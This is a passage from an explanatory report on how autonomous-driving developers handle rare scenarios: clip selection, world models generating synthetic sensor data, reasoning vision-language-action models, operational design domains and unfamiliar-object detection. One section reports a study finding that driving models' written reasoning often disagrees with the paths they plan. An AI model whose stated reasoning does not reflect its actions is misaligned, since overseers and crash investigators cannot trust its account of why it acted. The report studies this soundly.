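The curse of rarity also makes progress hard to see in an average loss. If 1 in 10,000 examples shows a rare scenario, and the model's loss on it is ten times as high as on the others, reducing that loss to zero would lower the average by only about 0.1%.

One of Waymo's results may reflect this difficulty. For the same amount of computation, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best driving model, so driving models do better with fewer parameters and more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because a model needs more data to learn the less common ways of driving. Another reason could be repetition in the data. They cut a new 16-second example from each recording every 1.5 seconds, so neighbouring examples overlap by about 90% and each adds little new information.

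Even for this data set, the researchers selected interesting and diverse driving from what the cars had recorded. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study with about 30,000 hours of driving, also stresses the importance of adding targeted data.

### Selecting rare clips

People can't watch hundreds of thousands of hours of video, so developers use software to search it. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at the Chinese company Meituan. A perception model lists the objects around the car in each clip, and a program selects clips with many different road users, such as pedestrians, tricycles and large vehicles. The researchers added clips with bad weather or high speeds, then balanced the collection so that ordinary scenes didn't dominate. They ended up with about 40,000 ten-second training clips,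 or 111 hours of video.

*WOD-E2E* (2025) is a public Waymo data set of 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in total, selected for scenarios that occur less than 0.03% of the time. According to *HERMES* (2026), they include vulnerable road users, blocked views and unusual behaviour by other road users. Developers can train on 2,037 of the segments, and the rest are for validation and testing.

The threshold of 0.03% is fairly high. Segments average about 11 seconds, so if the percentage refers to driving time, a scenario just below the threshold would fill one segment in every ten hours of driving. A scenario that a car meets once in 10 million miles is thousands of times rarer. Some segments may show scenarios that rare, but the threshold doesn't guarantee it.

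Waymo also scores models on these scenes with a new measure based on human raters' preferences. The usual method compares a model's planned path with the one the recorded driver took, which is unfair when several responses would have been reasonable.

Selecting clips costs much less than driving until enough examples turn up by chance, but a program can only select what it recognises. Cheng and colleagues trained a detector on 50,000 real clips and tested it on trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. The detector found 1 of the 99 examples. A search that relied on it would miss nearly every such truck, even if the fleet had recorded many of them.

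### Where the recordings come from

Selecting clips from fleet data can't add scenes from places where the cars have never driven. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* that even the largest company data sets reflect where companies choose to operate, which sensors they use and what they can release. Waymo carried passengers in 11 US metropolitan areas or regions in May 2026, while the world has over 12,000 cities. NVIDIA's public data set covers the United States and 24 European countries.

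Yoo and colleagues found 647 papers since 2012 that present new datasets of real driving. In recent years, these datasets have come from nearly 50 countries. Researchers rarely use most of them. To find out whether the neglected datasets contain anything new, Yoo and colleagues ran NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings of bad weather in Northern Europe and traffic in India. The model misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered most. These are individual examples without failure rates, so they don't show how often the model makes such mistakes.

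The objection matters a great deal to a company that expands or sells cars to people who may drive them anywhere. It matters less to a taxi service that stays in Phoenix, since recordings of Indian traffic add little to its coverage. Pooling the neglected data would help, but they come in incompatible formats and from different sensors, and even a small change in a sensor's position can noticeably reduce a model's accuracy.

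### How a world model generates sensor data

A driving world model is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record as a scene unfolds. Cheng and colleagues' M4World produces synchronised video from several cameras together with lidar data.

During training, an encoder compresses a real clip into a smaller array of numbers, x₀. A program then mixes this array with random noise, ε:

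x_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · x₀,

where t runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (the clean clip). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict x₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the clip. To generate a new clip, the program starts with pure noise and moves it step by step in the direction the network predicts. A decoder turns the result back into video.

Without further instructions, the network would produce a random road scene. Users can describe the weather and time of day in words, and supply the camera positions, the car's path and a map of the road. For each object, they provide a 3D box in every frame, a class such as "truck", and a picture and description of its appearance. The network converts all of this into numbers and uses them at every step. Neighbouring camera views also influence each other, so that a van leaving one view appears in the next. The same network can generate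 lidar data because they are represented as an image in which each pixel's value is a distance.

The model generates longer scenes in short pieces, using each piece as context for the next. Small errors would build up this way, so the researchers also trained the model on its own output, and it can now produce a coherent minute of video. Users can also give it a first image to continue from.

Generated clips come with labels because the user specifies where every object is. This saves a lot of work, but the video doesn't always match the labels. Cheng and colleagues used another AI model to check the objects in the generated video. It recognised the requested class 90.6% of the time, compared with 95.4% in real video, and judged that the object matched its description 59.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% in real video.

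### A truck full of trees

Tree-hauling trucks are an example of a rare scenario that such a generator can add. Cheng and colleagues found fewer than five clips of one in hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. They fine-tuned M4World on an equal mix of tree-hauling trucks and ordinary driving, generated 500 ten-second clips of these trucks in varied conditions, and added them to the detector's 50,000 real clips.

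The new detector, trained with 1.4 hours of synthetic video, found 69 of the 99 examples, which raised recall from 1.0% to 69.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary objects hardly changed (66.7% before and 66.8% after).

With so few recordings of these trucks, the experiment's 99 examples probably show only a handful of different vehicles. If the generator had learned from the same vehicles, the test was easier than it looks. The detector was also not compared with one trained on many copies of the few real clips, so some of the gain might have come from training on the truck more often, which doesn't require synthetic scenes.

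The truck also adds almost nothing to coverage, since five ten-second clips in 100,000 hours would be one part in 7 million of driving time. The effort is worthwhile if mistaking this truck for a hedge would cause a terrible crash, or if the detector has also become better at recognising other strange loads, such as hay or scaffolding. The researchers did not test other loads, and they fine-tune the generator separately for each rare case. If training on one case helps only with that case, the developers are on Koopman's second road, where each fix removes one of a million kinds of surprise.

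### Generating the views a dashcam misses

Many drivers have dashcams, which record far more places and odd events than any test fleet. But a dashcam records only the view ahead, while a driving model usually needs several views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing ones. The software first works out the camera's path and the distance to everything in the picture. It then projects the visible parts into the other cameras' views. For the rear cameras it uses earlier frames, since what was in front of the car a moment ago is now behind it. A generator similar to M4World's fills in the rest, so the event is real but its surroundings are partly invented.

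To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model, and let it drive through rare events in a simulator that responded to its actions. The table shows the average driving score (higher is better), with the collision rate in brackets. "NVIDIA" and "Waymo" refer to rare clips from those companies' data sets, with either the original side views or synthetic ones. The researchers also trained every fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary clips.

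| Rare clips added | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.457 (71.4%) | 0.534 (50%) | 0.575 (50%) | 0.683 (50%) | 0.534 (58.8%) |
| None, ordinary clips only | 0.659 (25%) | 0.670 (0%) | 0.733 (0%) | 0.936 (0%) | 0.716 (11.1%) |
| NVIDIA, real | 0.743 (0%) | 0.688 (0%) | 0.758 (0%) | 0.938 (0%) | 0.764 (0%) |
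| NVIDIA, synthetic | 0.747 (0%) | 0.662 (0%) | 0.717 (0%) | 0.935 (0%) | 0.748 (0%) |
| NVIDIA and Waymo, real | 0.691 (12.5%) | 0.691 (0%) | 0.735 (0%) | 0.958 (0%) | 0.736 (5.6%) |
| NVIDIA and Waymo, synthetic | 0.699 (12.5%) | 0.689 (0%) | 0.765 (0%) | 0.950 (0%) | 0.748 (5.6%) |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the score rose from 0.534 to 0.748 with synthetic NVIDIA clips, but ordinary clips alone raised it to 0.716, about 85% of that gain. The rare clips helped mainly at complex intersections. With synthetic side views, scores for the other three scenario types were slightly lower than with no rare clips.

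Synthetic views did almost as well as real ones, which is encouraging for anyone with a large collection of dashcam videos. The comparison slightly favors the synthetic views, because only two of the driving model's four views were synthetic. The other two were the original front view and an enlarged section of it.

The collision rates come from very few cases. The researchers ran 53 events twice each, but the percentages for the four types in the table are consistent with as few as 18 cases, including 8 at intersections, 2 with cyclists and 2 in work zones. With 18 cases, the difference between 5.6% and 0% would be a single collision.

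The Waymo clips, from WOD-E2E, made the model worse at complex intersections. Many of those test scenes had cones redirecting traffic, or a police officer or worker waving cars through. The NVIDIA clips included 671 examples of redirected traffic and 62 of people directing it, while the Waymo clips had 52 of the first and none of the second. The score fell just as much with real Waymo clips as with synthetic ones, so the generator was not the cause. Adding rare scenes of the wrong kind seems to have diluted the useful ones, although one extra collision is weak evidence.

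### Work zones rebuilt from dashcam videos

*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) builds simulations of roadworks from dashcam videos. The software matches each video to Google Street View images, whose locations are known, to find exactly where the car was. It then locates the cones, barriers and other vehicles in three dimensions and places everything on a public map. The result is 4,244 scenes from 17 US cities, in which a simulated car can choose its own path.

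Nobody could check so many scenes by hand, so the researchers had the simulator score the original human driver in each one. The drivers had finished without incident, so a low score probably meant the software had put a cone or a kerb in the wrong place. Drivers scored above 90 out of 100 in 2,201 scenes, just over half.

The researchers then tested planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the path, and gave them the exact positions of all objects. Three planners trained on a million examples of ordinary driving scored between 17.7 and 32.7. A planner with hand-written rules scored 53.0, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety check scored 57.5. All of them struggled to change lanes where the cones required it. Removing the other traffic improved most scores only slightly, so the main problem was the layout of the work zones.

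Training on the rebuilt scenes helped the weakest planner. Data from one city improved its score across all 17 cities, and data from ten cities produced most of the gain from the full set. Even then, it only matched another learned planner that had scored 24.0 without this training. The benefit of additional cities supports Yoo and colleagues' case for collecting data more widely, but these planners need much more than a few thousand scenes.

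The automatic check also tends to discard the most valuable scenes. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator lowers a driver's score for hard braking, near misses and crossing into a closed lane, even when a worker has directed the driver there. This means an accurate reconstruction of an emergency can fail the check. All the source videos were recorded by day and in good weather, so the collection has no work zones at night.

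### Can a generator produce something unknown?

A generator also learns from data, so it may only recombine what those data contain, and these experiments don't show otherwise. Cheng and colleagues found that M4World could not reliably draw rare objects after training on general driving data, so they needed real clips of the truck. In the other two projects, someone had already filmed every event.

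Recombination can still be very useful, as it was for the checkout detector trained on pasted baskets. Many gaps in driving data are also new combinations of familiar things, like a tree-hauling truck in snow at dusk, and a generator can produce any number of them.

A generator can also produce objects that a fleet has never recorded. M4World was made by training Wan2.1, a general video model, on driving data. In one demonstration, Cheng and colleagues used image-editing software to replace a bus with a cement mixer, and the model continued the scene with the cement mixer in it, without extra training. A developer could add a sofa to the road in the same way. But the developer still has to specify how the object moves, and if they are wrong about how a sofa tumbles at 100 km/h, the training data will be wrong too.

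The harder problem is that somebody has to think of a rare scenario before they can write a prompt for it. Cheng and colleagues generated tree-hauling trucks because they already knew that their detector missed them. Random prompts have the same limit as constrained random testing.

### Measuring realism and coverage

The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) concludes that better-looking video doesn't necessarily lead to safer driving, and that more generated data doesn't guarantee better models. A clip can look sharp while the other drivers in it behave in ways no real driver would. The usual realism scores compare the overall statistics of generated and real video, so if the real test clips are mostly ordinary, a generator can score well while generating rare scenes badly.

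Zeng and Dong argue that the field needs shared tests that connect such scores to crashes. One measure they propose is

closed-loop safety gap = F − S,

where F, between 0 and 1, is how well a model's predictions match recordings, and S is a safety score based on its collision rate in simulated driving. A model with F = 0.9 and S = 0.6 has a gap of 0.3, a warning that its predictions look better than its driving. But a model that scores 0.3 on both has no gap at all, so the measure is only useful alongside the two scores. Neither it nor the two other measures they propose, for smoothness and computing cost, indicates which scenarios a generator can produce.

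Developers could test the objection by removing every clip of, say, 50 kinds of scenario from the driving data of both the generator and the driving model. People who had not seen the list would write the prompts. The developers would then train one version of the driving model with the generated scenes and another with the same number of ordinary clips. If the first version did better on real recordings of the withheld kinds, the generator would have helped with scenarios unknown to everyone involved. The general video model that the generator is built on might have seen some of them on the internet, but that would be an advantage on the road as well.

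The test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Developers would need about 430 scenarios for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5%. A company with a large fleet could generate its synthetic scenes now, wait for its cars to record new kinds of scenario, and test both versions on those, which no prompt writer could have known about. If 0.12% of encounters are of a new kind, as in the Good–Turing example, and a car has one encounter per mile, collecting 430 would take about 360,000 miles, which is less than a day's driving for 3,000 robotaxis.

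## Driving models that reason: handling scenarios absent from training data

People can learn to drive in tens of hours because they already understand the world. A new driver who has never seen a sofa slide off a lorry can still react sensibly, because they know that sofas are heavy and that loose loads fall. The strongest argument against the coverage view is that a model with broad knowledge of the world could likewise work out what to do in kinds of scenario it had never encountered on the road.

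In the risk formula, such knowledge does not change coverage but lowers f(s), the probability of failure, in scenarios missing from the driving data. If the car in the earlier illustration mishandled 1 in 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios instead of 1 in 100, its failures in those scenarios would fall from 1,000 to 10, and the gaps in its data would add little risk.

Developers need far fewer recordings of rare scenarios if very different data, such as a photograph of a sofa in a living room, can prepare a car for a sofa on a motorway. A defender of the coverage view could still point out that a model gets its general knowledge from data too, and that a learner driver has already spent some 17 years in the physical world.

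### From web images to a planned path

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. An encoder cuts each image into small patches and converts them into arrays of numbers, which the network processes together with the words. Pretraining on huge collections of images and text, many from the web, teaches the network a good deal about what objects are and how they behave. A vision-language-action model also produces movements, which for a car means a path to follow.

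*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA built a driving model that reasons. NVIDIA started with Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model it had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to teach it everyday physics. The model then learned to predict how human drivers moved. NVIDIA's driving data, including the test data, came to 80,000 hours from 25 countries.

Next, the model learned to write down a reason before planning a path. NVIDIA prepared 700,000 video segments with short explanations, for example that the driver slowed down because the car ahead was braking. Models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations. The instructions allowed only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that explanations could not rely on later events. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded explanations that another AI model rated highly, movements that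 matched the explanation, and paths that were smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's.

In use, Alpamayo-R1 receives two seconds of video from two front cameras and writes its reasoning. A smaller network, the action expert, then turns random noise into a plan for the next six seconds, using the same method that M4World uses to generate video. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert has access to the images and the prompt as well as the reasoning. It can therefore plan a path from the images with little use of the text.

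### Gains on difficult scenes

NVIDIA fine-tuned one version of the model on paths with written reasoning and another on paths alone. Each version proposed six paths per scene, and NVIDIA measured the average distance over six seconds between the best of the six and the human driver's path. Training with reasoning reduced this error from 83 to 79 cm in ordinary scenes and from 99 to 87 cm in difficult ones. The larger gain in difficult scenes would be expected if reasoning helps the model generalise.

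In a simulator, the reasoning version left the road 35% less often than the version without reasoning and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. The test used 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, selected for dense traffic, in which the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. NVIDIA also tested the model in a real car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan.

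These results show that the model improved on difficult driving, but not that it could handle kinds of scenarios absent from its training data. NVIDIA took the training and test scenes from different regions, but it does not report separating them by kind of scenario. The best-of-six measure is also lenient, because a car can follow only one of the six paths.

NVIDIA (2026) announced a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, in June. Its reasoning model has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as earlier versions, and it can take input from cameras all around the car. NVIDIA promotes it for rare situations that are "difficult to anticipate and train for".

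### Whether the car follows its stated reasoning

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-west Germany. The scenes include roadworks, accidents, road closures, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h. Four of the models were built for driving, three were built for robots, and three were general-purpose, including GPT-5.6 Luna.

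Each model wrote what it intended to do and planned a path for the next five seconds. Software then checked whether the path matched the stated steering and acceleration in both an earlier and a later part, which made four actions per scene. Depending on the model, at least one action didn't match in 50% to 97% of scenes. This measure is strict because a single mismatch counts against the whole scene. Alpamayo 2's paths, for example, matched 56% of its individual actions, but all four in only 14% of scenes.

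The researchers also scored the paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed could score at most 7, and a reasonable path that ignored the navigation instruction at most 4. The table shows the results for the four driving models. For the last column, the researchers used a simple model of a car's motion to carry out the stated actions, instead of using the path the driving model had planned.

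| Model | Scenes with all stated actions carried out | Usual score | Score without reasoning | Score if the stated actions are carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Removing the reasoning made little difference to any of the models. The researchers also made the two Alpamayo models write increasingly random text, but the planned paths remained largely sensible even when the text was nonsense. The written reasoning therefore has only a weak influence on where these models drive. *VLADriveBench* (2026) notes that Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning specifically to align its reasoning with its actions, but the training was evidently insufficient.

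For eight of the ten models, carrying out the stated actions gave better paths than the ones the models planned. Wagner and colleagues conclude that when a model's reasoning and path disagree, the reasoning is usually right. The comparison somewhat favours the reasoning, because they had tuned their motion model on expert driving from the same data set, while the ten models had not trained on it. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, which planned the best paths of the ten, better than those their stated actions would have produced. Crash investigators could therefore not rely on these models' stated reasoning to explain why a car moved as it did.

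Wagner and colleagues also report that reasoning models generalise better to these scenes than older driving models, which scored between 2.74 and 3.52. AutoVLA doesn't fit this pattern, and the written reasoning can't explain the Alpamayo models' advantage, because they did just as well without it. The amount of driving data could explain that advantage. The public version of UniAD, one of the older models, learned from about six hours of data, whereas NVIDIA had 80,000 hours. The result therefore fits the coverage view as well as it fits the argument against it.

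### Reasoning as a training signal

Written reasoning can still help during training. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from recordings made in several US cities by Motional, a driverless-car company. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the front-camera video to assign each candidate clip a type from a fixed list and rate its difficulty from 1 to 10. An unusual object qualified a clip only if it changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. Human experts reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and accepted about 82% of them.

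AI models then annotated the clips, and people checked the results. The annotations describe where objects are, why the car acted as it did, and how risky the alternatives would have been. The researchers trained their planner, nuVLA, on the same clips with and without the annotations. The annotations raised its score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100 and reduced its average distance from the recorded path from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. The planner wrote no reasoning during these tests.

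A separate version that wrote its reasoning before planning scored 70.2, against 70.9 for a comparable version that did not. It also took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds.

Annotations seem to help because they add information about recorded scenes. A path shows that the car braked, while an annotation also identifies which object it braked for. This lets a model learn more from each clip, which differs from working out what to do in an unfamiliar scene. Some of Alpamayo-R1's gains may also come from this added information, because the versions NVIDIA compared differed in their training as well as in whether they wrote reasoning.

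When trained on NAVSIM, another driving data set, nuVLA scored 52.6 on the nuReasoning clips, 12 points below the version trained on those clips without their annotations. nuVLA is built on a pretrained vision-language model, but its general knowledge did not make up for the missing driving data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that different cameras may account for part of the gap.

The other result is more favourable. Alpamayo 1.5 had not trained on these clips, yet it scored 90.3 for avoiding collisions, about the same as three planners that had (88.9 to 90.9), though every version of nuVLA did better. Its overall score of 50.5 was the lowest, mainly because its paths were least like the recorded ones. Some of what Alpamayo had learned clearly carried over to new recordings, but the test can't show how much of that came from the web and how much from NVIDIA's own driving data.

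### What adaptation to driving erases

Adapting a vision-language model to driving can also damage the knowledge that made it attractive. Fine-tuning changes the parameters that store what the model learned earlier, and the resulting loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured it with images of rare things on or near roads, such as geese and ships. They gave each element e of a scene a rarity score

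r(e) = log((N + α) / (n_e + α)),

where N is the number of images in their collection, n_e is the number that contain e, and α is a small constant that limits the scores of extremely rare elements. They combined these scores for each image, took the rarest 1.25% of images, and selected 1,000 by hand.

They then asked models to name the noteworthy objects in each image. Another language model gave one point for each object clearly identified and half a point for each vague mention. A model's knowledge retention rate is its score after fine-tuning divided by its score before. Published driving models had retention rates between 30% and 74%. The best of them, RecogDrive-8B, fell from 55.2 to 41.3 out of 100 and overlooked kerbs and rocks that the original model had recognised. Models trained on several driving data sets generally retained more than those trained on one.

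The proposed remedy, the Driving Expert Adapter, leaves the original parameters unchanged. It adds learned instructions to the prompt, depending on the question, and activates small extra modules that suit the scene. The table compares it with two common methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. One of them, LoRA, also leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

| Version | Noteworthy objects | Knowledge retained | Traffic questions |
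|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| All parameters fine-tuned | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Driving Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

Fine-tuning all the parameters lowered the model's score on noteworthy objects by 13.2 points. Using the adapter reduced this loss by 5.4 points, about two-fifths, and also produced the best answers to questions about traffic.

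The model named fewer objects even though LoRA and the adapter leave the original parameters intact, so the added parts may be preventing it from using knowledge that is still in the network. A model trained on short answers about driving might also recognise a goose and not mention it. Mao and colleagues measured descriptions rather than driving, so their figures don't show how much more often a car would hit something. The scores before fine-tuning also weaken the generalisation argument. The original models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, scored only between 19 and 55, so much of the knowledge was missing from the start. Larger models such as Alpamayo 2 may do better.

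### Rare scenes that somebody recognised

All three data sets consist of scenarios that people or software could recognise as rare or difficult, which makes them known scenarios in ISO 21448's terms. Some are not rare on the road. Wagner and colleagues, for example, include night driving because only about 12% of scenes in nuScenes, a widely used data set, take place at night.

If Gemini fails to detect a danger, it will probably rate the clip as easy, and no human expert will review it. The test then omits that scene, even though driving models built on similar vision-language models may well misinterpret it too. Similarly, Mao and colleagues counted objects named in written annotations, so an object that nobody described could not make an image qualify as rare.

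Suppose that the selection software recognises 80% of difficult scenes, and that a driving model mishandles 10% of those and 50% of the rest. The benchmark reports a failure rate of 10%, but the true rate across all difficult scenes is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

More clips selected in the same way would make the figure of 10% more precise without bringing it any closer to 18%.

As with synthetic scenes, a fairer test would use new kinds of scenario that a fleet records after the model's training ends. People would have to review all the footage, not just the clips that software selects. At the rate in the Good–Turing example, finding 100 new kinds would take about 83,000 miles of driving. At 30 mph, that is nearly 2,800 hours of video, and reviewers might still miss some of the dangers.

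## Restricting the domain and detecting when the car has left it

Developers can also restrict the car's environment so that it meets fewer kinds of scenario. They specify the conditions the car can handle, keep it within them, and give it something safe to do if the conditions change during a trip. Every driverless taxi service operating today depends on this approach.

### Writing an ODD and enforcing it

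SAE International, an engineering association, defined the term operational design domain (ODD) in its standard J3016. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) added a common format for describing an ODD that both people and software can read. It arranges the conditions in a hierarchy. The drivable area, for example, has entries for type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface, while weather, light and other traffic have their own branches. The table shows part of an ODD for an invented taxi service.

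| Condition | Permitted | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets, no motorways | The route planner uses only approved roads |
| Surface | Dry or wet, no snow or ice | Staff suspend the service when the forecast is bad |
| Visibility | At least 60 metres | The car measures how far its sensors can see |
| Roadworks | None that close a lane | Staff update the map, and the car looks for cones |

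The first limit is easy to enforce because streets are fixed in place. The others depend on conditions that can change during a trip, so the car has to monitor them itself. It can sometimes adapt by slowing down instead of stopping. If fog reduces the sensors' range to 60 metres, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 80 km/h, but would need 148 metres from 130 km/h.

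ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions the car will face where its operator wants to use it. If the city has snow every January and the ODD excludes snow, the operator has to suspend service in January or improve the car. Regulators can also shrink an ODD, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

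### From traffic jams to 130 km/h

UN Regulation No. 157 began with a narrow domain. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway until they signal the person in the driver's seat to take over. When it came into force in January 2021, it limited these systems to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that WP.29 adopted an amendment in June 2022 that raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

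The United Nations' amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows a system to drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must carry out this manoeuvre, which usually ends with the car at a standstill. Stopping in lane is a nuisance in a traffic jam, but it could cause a serious crash on a fast-moving motorway.

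The regulation also specifies which collisions the system must avoid. If another vehicle cuts in while driving more slowly, the system has to prevent a crash as long as the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time margin a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay. At a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For cut-ins closer or more sudden than this, the regulation accepts that the system may not be able to avoid a collision.

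Widening the domain added new assumptions about other drivers. Before changing lanes, the system must check that it won't force a car coming up from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s² or to get closer than one second. If it detects no car, it must assume that one is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. If the system is driving at 100 km/h and a car approaches at 160 km/h, the sensors must detect it about 81 metres back. On a German motorway with no speed limit, a car may approach at 220 km/h, which raises the distance to 226 metres by the same calculation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later supplement limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

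### What still happens inside the boundary

Even in the original domain, barriers and a ban on pedestrians did not rule out every hazard. The regulation lists "unplanned events" that are unknown in advance but very likely to happen, including roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, emergency vehicles and a load falling from a truck. People also get out of broken-down cars on these roads. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h.

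An ODD removes whole categories of scenario, like black ice, from the risk formula, but most of the long tail can occur anywhere. A taxi that never leaves its approved streets can still encounter a burst water main, a film crew or a new kind of delivery robot, even if engineers have mapped those streets to the centimetre.

The car can therefore leave the domain in two ways. It may encounter a condition that the ODD excludes, such as fog, which engineers can give it a sensor and a limit to detect. It may also encounter something that nobody listed, and to detect that, it needs a measure of how unfamiliar its surroundings are.

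### Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

The percentages of an ordinary classifier are a poor measure of this, as the checkout that took a phone for a chocolate bar illustrated. If z_k is the classifier's raw score for class k, the percentage for that class is

e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a pedestrian gets raw scores of 12 for "pedestrian", 4 for "cyclist" and 3 for "car", and a sofa standing on end gets 4, −4 and −5. The classifier reports "pedestrian" at over 99.9% both times, because only the differences between the scores affect the percentages.

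In 2020, Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed using the total instead:

S = log Σ e^(z_j).

This is the energy score with its sign reversed. It is 12 for the pedestrian and 4 for the sofa, so a threshold of 8 would separate them. The method needs no extra training, so it is easy to add to an existing model. It works because training raises the scores of objects like those in the data and usually, but not always, leaves other objects with lower scores.

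In practice, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects overlap, so developers have to choose between missing unfamiliar objects and raising false alarms. The car treats any object that scores below the threshold as unfamiliar. Suppose that S is normally distributed with a mean of 12 for familiar objects and 6 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 2 for both, and that a car in a city passes 1,000 familiar objects per mile.

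| Threshold | Unfamiliar objects detected | Familiar objects flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | 95% | 8.8% | 88 per mile |
| 7.3 | 75% | 1% | 10 per mile |
| 5.8 | 46% | 0.1% | 1 per mile |
| 3.5 | 10% | 0.001% | 1 per 100 miles |

Passengers would accept only the taxi in the last row, and it misses nine out of ten unfamiliar objects. A better score, with the two averages six standard deviations apart instead of three, would let the car detect 96% of unfamiliar objects with one false alarm per 100 miles.

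Researchers test such methods on pictures of animals, odd vehicles and lost cargo on roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark that Robin Chan and colleagues released in 2021, tests how well models mark the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects. One of its measures is the share of ordinary pixels a model marks by mistake when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Even a 1% rate means about 20,000 wrongly marked pixels in every two-megapixel frame, so a model can score well on the benchmark and still be far from accurate enough for a car.

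The car can reduce false alarms by checking only objects in its path. If there are 10 such objects per mile, the threshold of 5.8 gives one false alarm per 100 miles and still catches 46%. But the car then has to predict what will enter its path. Uber's software ignored objects it classified as "other" unless they were directly in front of the car, and Herzberg was not directly in front of it until it was too late to avoid hitting her.

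### Familiar objects with an unfamiliar meaning

Suppose a police officer at a junction holds up a palm to stop traffic while the light is green. The model has seen thousands of people, uniforms, raised arms and green lights, so all of them get high scores and the car drives on. It is unfamiliar with the gesture overruling the light, and scoring objects individually can't detect that.

A traffic break is similar. A patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes of a motorway so that nobody overtakes it, usually to hold traffic back from debris or a crash further on. A driving system may recognise the patrol car correctly and still predict a gap on the left, where it should not go.

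Developers could score the whole scene instead, but nearly every street scene is new in some detail, so this would raise many more false alarms. A failed prediction is a more promising signal. If the light is green and none of the cars ahead move, something is probably wrong, and human drivers use this clue all the time. But the robotaxi doesn't have this clue when it is first in the queue, and the officer standing still with one arm raised doesn't contradict an ordinary prediction for a pedestrian.

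This matters for the fallbacks as well, because the car uses them only if it notices that it needs them.

### Stopping and asking for help

A driverless car has nobody to hand control to, so if it can't continue safely, it has to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. If the driving system is only uncertain about how to proceed, the car can slow down or stop and contact remote assistance. A person elsewhere looks at the camera images and answers a question, such as whether the road ahead is closed, or suggests a path, while the driving system continues to steer and brake.

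Waymo (2026) reported that on 17 February it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet was driving over 4 million miles and providing over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or at most 1 minute and 46 seconds per ride, so Waymo's cars evidently drive themselves most of the time. But the staffing doesn't show how often the cars send requests for help, because if each request took a minute, the agents could handle one for about every 6 miles the fleet drives.

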